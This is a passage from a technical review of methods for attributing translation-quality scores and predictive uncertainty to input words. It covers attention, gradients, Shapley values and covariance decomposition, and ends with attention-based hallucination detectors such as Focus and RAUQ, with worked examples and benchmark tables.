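| Gradient times attention output | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| Gradient times hidden state | 0.678 | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.656 | 0.654 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.592 | 0.697 |
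| LIME | 0.589 | 0.647 |

All three forms of attention beat all three gradient methods for both kinds of word. This is the strongest evidence for attention among the tests with human labels, particularly because every method was used to explain the same kind of model.

However, the result depends on choosing the right head. The best single head had an AUC of 0.79 for wrong words in the translation, but averaging all the heads in its layer gave only 0.74, slightly below the 0.762 for gradient times attention output. Treviso and colleagues needed validation sentences with marked errors to find the best head. They had hundreds of heads to choose from but only about one gradient score per layer, so the best head is more likely than the best gradient score to look good by luck.

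Luck isn't the main explanation, though, because attention also did well on new sentences. For the competition, they averaged the scores from attention times value length over several models. The entry had the best overall results among those that trained without any word labels, although another team did about as well or better on Russian–German. A team from the Technical University of Darmstadt submitted a combination of gradient methods. The AUCs for wrong words in the translation were:

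| Language pair | Treviso and colleagues | Darmstadt gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian–English | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Romanian–English | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Russian–German | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| German–Chinese | 0.68 | 0.51 |

For Romanian–English, the two teams' models predicted the sentence scores equally well, both with a correlation of 0.90, so a better model of translation quality doesn't explain the gap. But the Darmstadt team took its gradients at the word vectors, which the competition's organisers suspect is why it did badly. The comparison by Treviso and colleagues is fairer to gradients because it used vectors from inside the network, and there attention beat the best gradient method by only 0.05.

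A team from Kyoto won the competition with another attention-based method. But the team had trained the attention weights on artificial word labels, so the win doesn't show what attention learns from sentence scores alone.

### Plausible explanations and the model's reasons

A high AUC shows that an explanation is plausible, since it matches what people marked. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the quality model based its score on the same errors, as Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras hypothesized. They also found that the words with the highest attributions tended to be rare in the translation system's training data when a translation's predicted score was low, and common when it was high. The model may therefore treat rare words as a sign of poor quality. If it lowered a score because of a rare but correct word, a faithful method would highlight that word, which would lower the method's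 AUC.

Leave-one-out has a related problem. It measures a word's effect on the score quite directly, by replacing the word with a mask token, yet it found wrong words in the translation only a little better than chance. Masking a correct word also damages a translation, so it may change the predicted score as much as masking an error. Leave-one-out is therefore unsuitable for finding errors, though it may still be faithful to the model.

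A method that finds the errors perfectly may still not locate their cause. In the upper layers, where the best heads were, the vector at each position contains information from both sentences. A head may give a large weight to "Austria" because the model has already detected that the word doesn't match the Romanian source. The weight then shows where the model stores evidence of the error, but that evidence came from comparing two words.

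A quality score also doesn't measure uncertainty. A quality model can be certain that a translation is terrible, and attributing its low score to particular words would then explain a confident judgement. The translation system's own uncertainty is separate from both the quality score and the quality model's uncertainty. Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras used it as a benchmark by giving output words higher error scores when the system had assigned them lower probabilities. This method had an AUC of 0.74 for Romanian–English, 0.69 for Estonian–English and 0.64 for Nepali–English. For Estonian–English, it did better than both attention and integrated gradients.

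Words that the translation system was uncertain about are wrong more often than others, but uncertainty is far from the same as error. A system that gives "begin" and "start" a probability of one half each is uncertain, although both may be correct. It can also give a wrong word a probability close to one. People marking errors would mark only the second case, but an explanation of the system's uncertainty should cover only the first.

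## Attributing the uncertainty itself

An attribution can explain a measure of uncertainty, such as the entropy or the dropout variance, instead of a prediction or a quality score. Each word's score then describes its effect on that measure, and it can be negative if the word makes the model more certain.

### The gradient of the entropy

Backpropagation can start from the entropy, because the entropy is a smooth function of the logits. Under the softmax, raising the logit of outcome $c$ raises its own probability and lowers all the others:

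$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c(1 - p_c) & \text{if } j = c \\ -p_j\, p_c & \text{if } j \neq c \end{cases}$$

Applying the chain rule to $H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c} = -\sum_j (\log p_j + 1)\, \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial z_c} = -p_c\,(\log p_c + H)$$

Raising the logit of a leading outcome therefore lowers the entropy, and raising the logit of an unlikely one increases it. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradient from the logits back to the word vectors. The entropy gradient takes every possible outcome into account, whereas uncertainty backpropagation started only from the token that the parser chose.

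With two outcomes and a difference $m$ between their logits, the formula reduces to

$$\frac{dH}{dm} = -m\,p\,(1-p)$$

In "the flight is at 9 in the morning", "9" added 3 to the logits of both readings and "morning" added 3 to 9 a.m. only, so $m$ is 3 and the derivative is about −0.14. Multiplying the derivative by each word's contribution to $m$ gives −0.41 for "morning" and 0 for "9". The negative score is correct because "morning" removed most of the uncertainty, and neither of the 2018 methods could have produced it.

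But the gradient is zero when the entropy is highest, which is when an explanation is most needed, because a smooth function has no slope at its maximum. In "the flight is at 9 o'clock", with both readings equally likely, $m$ and the derivative are both 0, so every word gets a score of zero. The same happens with any number of outcomes $n$ if each has probability $1/n$, since $\log p_c = -\log n$ and $H = \log n$ cancel. A language model that divides its probability evenly between two tokens, with almost nothing left for the rest of its vocabulary, has practically the same problem.

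The gradient also vanishes when the model is completely certain. With two outcomes, it is largest when the more likely one has a probability of about 0.82.

Another difficulty is that entropy can rise and then fall as a word's contribution changes. In the example with contributions of +3 and −2, entropy gradient times input gives the first word −0.59 and the second +0.39. These scores correctly identify the second word as the one that raises the entropy. Weakening the first word slightly would make the model less certain, as its negative score implies. But removing the word lowers the entropy, because the model then confidently predicts the other output.

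### Paths from a certain input to an uncertain one

Integrated gradients can account for entropy even where the gradient at the input is zero, because they use the gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input. With entropy as the target, the scores add up to $H(x) - H(x')$, the entropy of the input minus that of the baseline, so the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. both for "the flight is at 9 o'clock" and when all the word vectors are zero. Both entropies are then 0.69, and the scores for the sentence add up to zero.

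A better baseline here would be "the flight is at 9 a.m.", where the entropy is close to zero. The scores then add up to about 0.69. All of this goes to "o'clock", the word a user should change, because integrated gradients multiply by the difference between the two inputs, which is zero for the other words. However, someone has to find this baseline first, and finding it already answers most of the question of which word makes the model uncertain.

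Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, automated the search for images. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate images from a short list of numbers. For each uncertain image, they searched for a similar generated image that the classifier put in the same class with almost no uncertainty. They then moved from that image to the original by changing the numbers, so that every step was also a realistic image. A straight line between the two images would pass through unrealistic blends.

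To test the scores, they blurred the pixels that supposedly contributed most to the uncertainty and measured how much of the entropy disappeared. The table gives the best reduction up to the 5% point of the test:

| Baseline and path | Digits | Clothing | Smiles | Arched eyebrows | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain baseline, straight path | 51% | 20% | 8% | 10% | 12% |
| Similar certain image, straight path | 87% | 43% | 18% | 21% | 15% |
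| Similar certain image, generated path | 87% | 39% | 32% | 24% | 17% |

The better baseline helped on all five tasks. The generated path helped only on photographs of faces, probably because, in the other tasks, a straight line between two similar low-resolution images already stays close to realistic ones. Perez and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the strength of the blur.

Text is harder, because a point halfway between two word vectors usually isn't the vector of any word. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) examined the gradients along the standard path from all-zero vectors to the input in a LLaMA 3.2 model. Near the zero end, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, which they attribute to attention sinks. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest. As a result, integrated gradients obscured "Columbia",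 the word that seemed to have led the model to predict "liberal". They used the method to explain a logit, but using it to explain entropy would involve the same path.

UA-Backprop, the method from *Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoids vanishing gradients by passing shares of the uncertainty back, much as Dong and colleagues did. The important difference is that it starts by splitting the entropy into its terms, $-p_c \log p_c$, and passes each term back through the logits to the input. In the sentence with "morning", 9 p.m. has a probability of only 0.05 but accounts for 76% of the entropy. If each term goes entirely to its own logit and is divided among the words in proportion to their contributions, "morning" receives 12% of the uncertainty, compared with 50% when the whole score started at 9 a.m.

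The scores are still never negative, so UA-Backprop can't show that "morning" reduced the uncertainty. In a similar test on four image datasets, blurring guided by its scores removed an average of 61% of the uncertainty that comes from the model itself, compared with 56% for integrated gradients and 54% for the plain gradient.

### Variance as disagreement between runs

Dropout variance measures how much a model's predictions differ across several runs, so we can look for the words that the runs treated differently. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) divides the variance according to those differences.

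Suppose that an attribution method has divided the output $y_m$ of each run $m$ among the words, so that word $i$ contributes $R_{m,i}$ and the contributions add up to $y_m$. The difference between a run's output and the average output is then the sum of the differences for the individual words:

$$y_m - \bar y = \sum_i \big(R_{m,i} - \bar R_i\big)$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the runs gives

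$$s^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \operatorname{Cov}(R_i, R_j)$$

The covariance of two words is positive if their contributions tend to rise and fall together from run to run, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. The covariance of a word with itself is its variance. The covariances of all pairs of words form a table whose entries add up exactly to the variance of the output. Bley and colleagues get the same table by writing the variance as a sum of products of outputs and dividing each product among pairs of input features.

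Suppose that in two dropout runs, word A contributes 3 both times, while word B contributes 0 and then 2. The outputs are 3 and 5, so the variance is 1. Word A's contribution has no variance and no covariance with B's, so B receives all of the uncertainty. This is right because only B's contribution changed between the runs.

The 2018 scheme would wrongly assign 75% of the variance to A, because it bases each word's share on its average contribution, and the averages are 3 and 1. A's contribution is large but stable, and the uncertainty comes entirely from the other word.

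There are two simple ways to turn the table into one score per word. The diagonal keeps only each word's own variance. The row sum adds the word's covariances with all the others, which gives $\operatorname{Cov}(R_i, y)$. Suppose A contributes 0 and 4, and B contributes 2 and 0, so the outputs are 2 and 4 and the variance is again 1. The diagonal gives A a score of 4 and B a score of 1, which add up to five times the variance. The row sums are 2 and −1, because B's contributions partly cancel the variation in A's. Only the row sums add up to the variance, and only they can show, with a negative score, that a word reduced it.

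The row sums also show when the 2018 methods would be correct. If every run divides its output in the same proportions $a_i$, then $R_{m,i} = a_i\, y_m$ and

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R_i, y) = a_i\, s^2$$

The attention method distributes the uncertainty of one output token in exactly this way, with $a_i$ as the attention weight. Uncertainty backpropagation does the same with $a_i$ as the backpropagated share. Both methods therefore assume that dropout changes the size of the output but not each word's relative contribution. In the worked example, however, A's proportion fell from 100% to 60%.

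Recording the attention weights in every run wouldn't be enough to fix this. The weights add up to one in each run, so their covariances always add up to zero. The weights can show that the model's attention shifted, but not how much of the output's variance the shift caused.

A gradient can do better without any special rules. If the contributions come from gradient times input, then applying gradient times input directly to the variance gives

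$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} s^2 = 2\operatorname{Cov}(R_i, y)$$

This gives the same ranking as the row sums, and in the worked example it attributes everything to B. The 2018 scheme therefore goes wrong mainly because it divides the prediction instead of the variance, not because its rules for passing shares back are too simple.

Bley and colleagues tested their method on seven regression datasets, including house prices, wine quality and electricity prices. They removed the input features in order of score, filled in plausible values based on the remaining features, and measured how quickly the variance fell. Lower numbers in the table are better. The ensembles consisted of ten separately trained networks, and the dropout results used ten runs of one network:

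| Method | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with relevance propagation, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance with relevance propagation, row sums | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Covariance with gradient times input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Covariance with gradient times input, row sums | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Relevance propagation from the variance | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Gradient times input of the variance | 0.338 | 0.432 |
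| Integrated gradients of the variance | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Estimated Shapley values of the variance | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Plain gradient of the variance | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The diagonal of the covariance table with relevance propagation had the best average score for both kinds of model, though not the best score on every dataset. Its advantage over ordinary relevance propagation was fairly small. Ordinary relevance propagation divides each run's squared deviation from the average according to the contributions in that run, so it is the method in the benchmark most similar to the 2018 scheme. In the worked example, it would attribute 80% of the uncertainty to A. In real data, large contributions and unstable ones may rarely be as distinct as they are in the example.

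The diagonal did better than the row sums, which is surprising because the diagonal ignores how features interact. Bley and colleagues suggest that the interactions become unreliable as the test removes more features and the input moves away from the original.

They also ran a test where they knew the cause of the uncertainty. They trained five image classifiers on faces without eyeglasses, then showed them faces with eyeglasses. The covariance method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses, and this share fell after they trained the classifiers on the missing images. The result was the same with hats. Someone could run the same kind of test on a semantic parser by leaving a word out of its training data and checking whether a method highlights that word.

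Most of the data were tabular, with a few time series and the face images, and none were text. Nothing in the derivation prevents using the method on a parser or a language model, but it requires a separate attribution for every run. It also explains only disagreement between runs, so it can't explain an ambiguity that every run treats the same way.

### Confidence scores for language models

Repeated runs are expensive for a large language model, so Liu and colleagues looked for a measure of confidence that needs only one forward and one backward pass. Let $y$ be the model's final vector, from which it computes the logits as $z = Wy$. The length of $y$ scales all the logits:

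$$z = \beta\, \hat z, \qquad \beta = \lVert y \rVert_2, \qquad \hat z = W \hat y$$

Here $\hat y$ is $y$ divided by its length. For a fixed $\hat z$, a larger $\beta$ spreads the logits further apart and so makes the distribution more concentrated. Temperature Scope scores each token by how sensitive this length is to its word vector $x_t$:

$$\text{score}_t = \lVert \hat y^{\top} J_t \rVert_2, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

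This is the gradient norm of $\beta$. The link to entropy comes from differentiating $H$ with respect to $\beta$ while the shape of the logits, $\hat z$, stays fixed:

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\, \operatorname{Var}_p(\hat z)$$

$\operatorname{Var}_p(\hat z)$ is the variance of $\hat z$ over the vocabulary, weighted by the output probabilities. For instance, if $\hat z$ is (1, 0), raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 lowers the entropy from 0.58 to 0.19. The factor $-\beta \operatorname{Var}_p(\hat z)$ is the same for every input token, so under this condition ranking tokens by their effect on $\beta$ is the same as ranking them by their effect on the entropy.

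But the condition leaves out the main way words resolve an ambiguity. If the two leading logits are equal, raising both from 2 to 6 leaves the choice between them just as uncertain. A word like "morning" settles the choice by changing the logits' relative sizes, which the formula holds fixed.

The condition is also hard to meet in practice. In the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the last step before the logits scales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each entry by a learned number. If these numbers are 1 and 2, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) become (1, 0) and (0, 2). The length of $y$ can therefore change only if its direction changes too. Temperature Scope may still be a useful indicator of confidence, but the equivalence with entropy describes a change that can't occur in these models.

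Liu and colleagues intended the score mainly for predicting sequences of numbers. In this task, the model's probabilities often form a bell-shaped curve over neighbouring numbers, and $\beta$ is inversely proportional to the curve's variance. When LLaMA 3.2 continued a chaotic sequence, the highest scores fell on earlier stretches that resembled the most recent one. In a random sequence, later numbers generally scored higher, but so did the first tokens. Liu and colleagues again attribute the first tokens' high scores to attention sinks, so gradients don't avoid the problem entirely.

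Their other new method, Fisher Scope, measures how strongly a token can change the whole output distribution. It finds the direction in which a small change to $y$ would alter the probabilities most, then measures how far each word vector can move $y$ in that direction. Unlike the entropy gradient, this measure doesn't vanish when two outcomes are tied. When the model was unsure how to phrase a whole clause in a translation of Dante, Fisher Scope spread the scores over several words of the Italian phrase.

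When only two outcomes are likely, Fisher Scope finds the direction that changes the difference between their logits, and its scores rank words by the gradient norm of that difference. For a single output token and small additive noise, the 2018 noise test estimated the same ranking. Like that test, Fisher Scope therefore finds words that could change the choice, but doesn't show whether they raise or reduce the uncertainty. Temperature Scope also uses a norm, so its scores don't show this either.

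Liu and colleagues tested the scores on LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage, and on IWSLT2017, a set of German-to-English translations. They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% highest-scored tokens with zero vectors and measured how far the log-probability of the correct token fell. In the table, a larger fall is better, and "baseline" is the better of integrated gradients and gradient times input:

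| Model | LAMBADA: baseline | Temperature | Fisher | IWSLT2017: baseline | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.72 | 1.86 | 1.77 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.36 | 1.29 | 1.39 |
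| Gemma 3 4B | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 0.99 | 1.20 |

The better of the two new methods significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 settings, though often by a small margin. In the two exceptions, both translation settings, the result was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients was clearly better for Gemma 3 4B. Choosing the best method in each setting slightly favours the new methods, but Fisher Scope alone had a better average than the baselines in 11 settings, and Temperature Scope did in nine.

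The results are good evidence that both new methods find influential tokens, even though neither uses information about which token is correct. They don't show whether the methods find important tokens better than attention weights do, because attention wasn't among the baselines. The test also measured the probability of the correct token rather than uncertainty, even for Temperature Scope. Testing whether Temperature Scope explains uncertainty would require measuring the entropy after each removal.

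### Words whose removal raises confidence

Removing words can give a signed explanation of uncertainty without any gradients. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations*, Chen, Du and Ji used leave-one-out on the probability of the predicted class, $f_{\hat y}$, and kept the sign:

$$S_i = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(x_{\setminus i})$$

Attribution papers usually highlight the words with the highest scores. Chen, Du and Ji instead looked at words with negative scores, whose removal makes the model more confident, and called them uncertain words. In one example, a model classified a text as positive with 69% confidence. Removing "dreadful" and "hard" raised this to 93%.

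This works for the example with contributions of +3 and −2. Removing the second word raises the probability of the predicted output from 0.73 to 0.95, so its score is −0.22, while the first word scores 0.61. With two classes, greater confidence in the predicted class also means lower entropy, so the method measures uncertainty directly in these tasks, although it wouldn't always do so with more classes.

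The researchers tested BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, toxic comments and tweets by US senators. They first calibrated the models, adjusting the probabilities so that predictions with 80% confidence, for instance, are correct about 80% of the time. They then scored each word both by removing it alone and by estimating its Shapley value from 200 random subsets of the other words. Removing the five or ten words with the most negative scores raised the average confidence with both methods, and the Shapley values generally worked better.

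The words linked to uncertainty fell into two main groups. Some were evidence for the opposite class, such as "bad" in reviews that RoBERTa classified as positive. Others were negations such as "no" and "not", which were not among the most important words for the label. A display that highlights only the reasons for a prediction would therefore leave them out.

Chen, Du and Ji also showed the explanations to workers on a crowdsourcing website. The workers guessed the predicted class from the important words, then judged whether removing the uncertain words would raise the model's confidence. They did better on the uncertainty question in nine of twelve combinations of model, dataset and method. For example, with BERT, film reviews and scores computed by removing single words, they correctly answered 87% of the uncertainty questions and guessed 63% of the predicted classes.

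This comparison is weak evidence of how well people understood the uncertainty. The researchers chose the highlighted words because removing them should raise confidence, so someone who always answered yes would probably have scored very well. Guessing the label, by contrast, required choosing between two classes. A fairer test would have mixed the highlighted words with random ones.

The workers' preferences are more informative. Of those asked, 71% wanted to see the words that made the model uncertain as well as the important ones. They also judged that 73% of the uncertainty explanations identified words that greatly limited the model's confidence. This suggests people would find such a display useful, but the researchers didn't test whether it helped anyone correct or reword a text.

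The method is best suited to inputs with conflicting evidence, because deleting an ambiguous phrase such as "9 o'clock" adds uncertainty instead of removing it.

### Clarifying an ambiguous phrase

Clarifying a phrase instead of deleting it avoids this problem. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) uses one language model to find the ambiguous phrases in an input and another to write possible clarifications of each. A third model answers the question under every combination of clarifications, and a fourth groups answers that have the same meaning. The entropy then measures how spread out the answers are across these groups.

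Let $Y$ be the answer, $x$ the input and $C$ the clarifications. The total entropy has two parts:

$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

The last term is the average entropy that remains after clarifying everything. $I(Y; C \mid x)$ is the reduction in entropy, which Lee and colleagues treat as the uncertainty caused by the input. For "9 o'clock", the entropy is 0.69 before clarification and 0 after either "a.m." or "p.m.", so the full 0.69 is attributed to the phrase. If a model is unsure because it lacks the relevant knowledge, the entropy stays high after clarification and is not attributed to any phrase. Neither attention weights nor entropy gradients distinguish ambiguous input from missing knowledge.

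When several phrases are ambiguous, the effect of clarifying one can depend on the others. Consider the question "Does the 9 o'clock flight land before the 8 o'clock train leaves?", with both on the same day. If all four combinations of a.m. and p.m. are equally likely, the answer is yes only for a morning flight and an evening train, and its entropy is 0.56. Clarifying either time first reduces the entropy by an average of 0.22, and clarifying the other then removes the remaining 0.35.

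If each phrase received the reduction it brings when clarified last, the two scores would be 0.35 each and add up to 0.69, more than the total. Lee and colleagues therefore use Shapley values, which average the reduction over every order of clarification:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|A|!\,(n - |A| - 1)!}{n!}\; I(Y; C_k \mid x, C_A)$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ ambiguous phrases, and $A$ is the set the user has already clarified. In the example, each time gets (0.22 + 0.35)/2, or 0.28, and the two scores add up to 0.56.

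Lee and colleagues report state-of-the-art ambiguity detection on two benchmarks, AmbigQA and AmbiEnt. They also applied the method to medical dialogues, where it located patients' statements that needed more detail. Detecting ambiguity is useful for an assistant that asks follow-up questions, but detecting it well doesn't prove that the scores divide the uncertainty correctly.

The estimates also rely on the questionable assumption that clarifications of each phrase can be generated independently. Lee and colleagues motivate the Shapley values with the sentence "The man in the suit walked into the bank", where learning that the man is a robber rules out a riverbank. Their procedure would still include the combination of a robber and a riverbank. Such impossible readings can add uncertainty that a reader of the sentence would not have.

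The number of combinations also grows quickly. Four phrases with three clarifications each produce 81 versions of the question, and the model has to answer each version several times to estimate the entropy. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, gradients or attention weights, but its scores depend on the phrases and clarifications that the helper models propose. A phrase they overlook gets no score, even if it made the answer very uncertain.

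## Attention as a signal of uncertainty in translation and language models

Attention weights could show that a model is uncertain without showing which input words are responsible. Suppose a head gives the previous token a weight of 0.9 whenever the model is confident and 0.3 whenever it is uncertain. A low weight would identify every uncertain output, but it would always be on the previous token, whatever had caused the uncertainty. Most research on attention and uncertainty since 2017 has looked for signals of this kind.

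### Scattered attention in translation

Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, assumed that a confident translation system attends to only one or two source words at a time and covers each source word about once. For $K$ source words, their confidence score is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log\Big(1 + \big(1 - \textstyle\sum_t r_{t,k}\big)^2\Big) - H_{\text{out}} - H_{\text{in}}$$

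The first term penalises source words that receive too little or too much attention in total. A word's penalty is 0 if its total is 1, 0.49 if its total is 0.2, and 1.18 if its total is 2.5. $H_{\text{out}}$ is the average entropy of the output tokens' attention weights, which is high when attention is scattered. $H_{\text{in}}$ is the average entropy of the weights that each source word receives, after they are rescaled to sum to 1.

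The score worked on extreme cases. One system turned a sentence about traffic accidents in Latvia into a fluent sentence about the "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue", which scored −5.85. A good translation of another sentence scored −2.02.

The score did much worse on ordinary translations. Volunteers compared the output of two systems for 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. Kendall's τ between their preferences and the score was 0.086 for translation into Latvian and −0.153 for translation into English. The score matched the volunteers' preference in about 54% of the pairs for Latvian and only 42% for English. One reason was that it penalised good but free translations, in which some words have no clear counterpart in the source.

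Bad translations can also have neat attention weights. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (2018) gives an example that scored 95% because its attention weights matched the words one to one. Adding a penalty for translations too similar to the source text reduced the score to 25%.

Rikters and Fishel nevertheless reported gains of up to 2.22 BLEU points from using the score to discard the worse half of some machine-translated training data. Filtering probably works better than ranking because it mainly has to remove outright failures.

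Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*, ran a larger test with transformers. Professional translators rated 1,000 test translations in each of six language pairs from 0 to 100. The researchers then correlated the ratings with the entropy of the attention weights, the average log-probability of the output tokens, and the mean and variance of that average over 30 dropout runs. The table reverses the signs for variance and entropy, so higher numbers are better throughout:

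| Measure | Sinhala–English | Nepali–English | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | English–German | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | 0.399 | 0.482 | 0.486 | 0.647 | 0.208 | 0.257 |
| Dropout mean | 0.460 | 0.558 | 0.642 | 0.693 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Dropout variance | 0.307 | 0.299 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.164 | 0.232 |
| Attention entropy, all heads | 0.10 | 0.205 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.090 | 0.112 |
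| Attention entropy, best head | 0.255 | 0.381 | 0.416 | 0.636 | 0.241 | 0.168 |

Averaged over all heads, attention entropy predicted translation quality less well than the output probability in every language pair. The best single head did better than dropout variance in four of the six pairs, and for Romanian–English it nearly matched the output probability, but finding that head requires human ratings.

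Dropout variance, which both 2018 methods traced back to the input, was a fairly poor predictor. Fomicheva and colleagues say this is because variance ignores the probability itself. They also think scattered attention isn't necessarily a bad sign, because words in different languages often don't correspond one to one.

These results support attention entropy as a modest signal of translation quality, which is only indirectly related to uncertainty. Attention entropy can't identify which input words cause uncertainty, because it ignores which word has which weight. For example, attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 have the same entropy whichever word receives the 0.8.

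### Passing uncertainty from earlier tokens to later ones

Language models can also hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. One such error can lead to others that look certain. Suppose a model wrongly writes that someone was born in Lyon, giving "Lyon" a probability of 0.3, and then adds "France" with a probability of 0.95. "France" gets a high probability only because it follows "Lyon".

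*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called Focus. It gives each token a score based mainly on probability and entropy, then uses the attention weights to add uncertainty from the earlier tokens that the model attends to.

In a simplified version of the method, each token's starting uncertainty score is the negative logarithm of its probability. Suppose this is 1.20 for "Lyon" and 0.05 for "France". If "France" gives "Lyon" an attention weight of 0.8, the method adds 0.8 × 1.20 = 0.96 to the score for "France", raising it to 1.01. If a later token gives "France" a weight of 0.5, the method adds 0.51 to that token's score, so uncertainty about "Lyon" can affect scores well beyond the next word. The full method also uses a separate model to score the text, and takes account of named entities and of keywords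 selected by their rarity.

Focus uses arithmetic similar to the 2018 attention method of Dong and colleagues, but it passes uncertainty forward to later words of the answer instead of back to the input words. It could therefore show that "France" is doubtful because "Lyon" is, but not which words of the question made the model unsure about "Lyon".

Even finding the doubtful words in the answer is difficult. *HalluEntity* (2025) tested five uncertainty-based methods, including Focus, and found that they struggled to locate hallucinated content. They tended to mark too much of the text, because token probabilities often don't separate true content from false. It helped to adjust how Focus filters words by type and passes on uncertainty.

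### A drop in attention to the previous token

RAUQ, a more recent method, uses attention both to pass on uncertainty and to detect it directly. In *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in the portrait of Henry VIII. The model wrongly answered "a falcon". One head gave a fairly large weight to the previous token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply. The researchers found similar drops in other models and in summaries and translations. Averaging across all the heads in a layer largely hid the difference between correct and incorrect answers.

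RAUQ therefore selects one head in each layer, the one with the largest average weight on the previous token in the answer. This needs no training, unlike AT2's learned head coefficients. For each answer token $i$, RAUQ then computes a confidence score from the token's probability $p_i$, the selected head's weight on the previous token, $r_{i,i-1}$, and the previous token's confidence:

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\, p_i + (1 - \alpha)\, r_{i,i-1}\, c_{i-1}$$

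The uncertainty of the answer in that layer is the average of $-\log c_i$ over the answer's tokens. The final score is the highest of these averages across the middle layers.

Suppose an answer has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. If the selected head gives the previous token a weight of 0.8 at the second and third tokens, the confidence scores are 0.90, 0.76 and 0.66, and the uncertainty is 0.27. If the weight is instead 0.1 at the second token, the scores are 0.90, 0.25 and 0.34, and the uncertainty is 0.85. A measure based only on the token probabilities would be the same in both cases.

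The researchers tested RAUQ on 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how well an uncertainty score improves the average quality of the remaining answers when one discards the most uncertain ones. Chance level is 0 and the best possible result is 1. The averages over all the datasets were:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Falcon 3 10B |
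|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Focus | 0.331 | 0.264 | 0.392 | 0.278 |
| SAR, which samples several answers | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.275 |
| Attention Score, without head selection | 0.069 | 0.078 | 0.087 | 0.094 |

RAUQ had the best average for all four models, although its lead over perplexity was tiny for Qwen. It added only 0.3% to the running time, while the sampling methods took at least five times as long as generating the answer alone. Focus has a more elaborate design but did better than perplexity only for Gemma.

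It is harder to say how much of RAUQ's success comes from attention. Removing the attention weight from the formula lowered RAUQ's score for Llama from 0.413 to 0.330, but the remaining formula is a running average of the probabilities, which does worse than perplexity. The gap of 0.043 between RAUQ and perplexity is therefore a fairer estimate of what attention adds. This estimate may not be stable, because Vazhentsev and colleagues report an average of only 0.388 for RAUQ in another comparison with what appears to be the same setup. Most of the difference comes from one summarisation dataset, on which RAUQ scored 0.452 in one comparison and 0.157 in the other.

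For models trained to follow instructions, RAUQ replaces the probability with an entropy-based score and sets $\alpha$ to 0.9, so the part of the formula that uses attention and the previous token has a weight of only 0.1. RAUQ's average over two such models was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for token entropy alone. Attention therefore seems to add less for the kind of model that most people use.

The paper also makes a rare comparison of attention and gradients as signals of uncertainty. It replaces the attention weights with scores from integrated gradients, computed at the layer that follows each attention step. The average over seven datasets was 0.440 with gradients and 0.444 with attention. Since the two are about equally informative here, attention's advantage is that it takes little computation.

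RAUQ can still miss confident errors. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, half of the 20 answers with the lowest uncertainty scores were wrong, compared with 95% of the 20 with the highest. Most of the errors among the low-scoring answers were common misbeliefs. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) criticizes tests of hallucination detectors more generally, because nearly all of them use general-purpose benchmarks that don't clearly distinguish types of hallucination.

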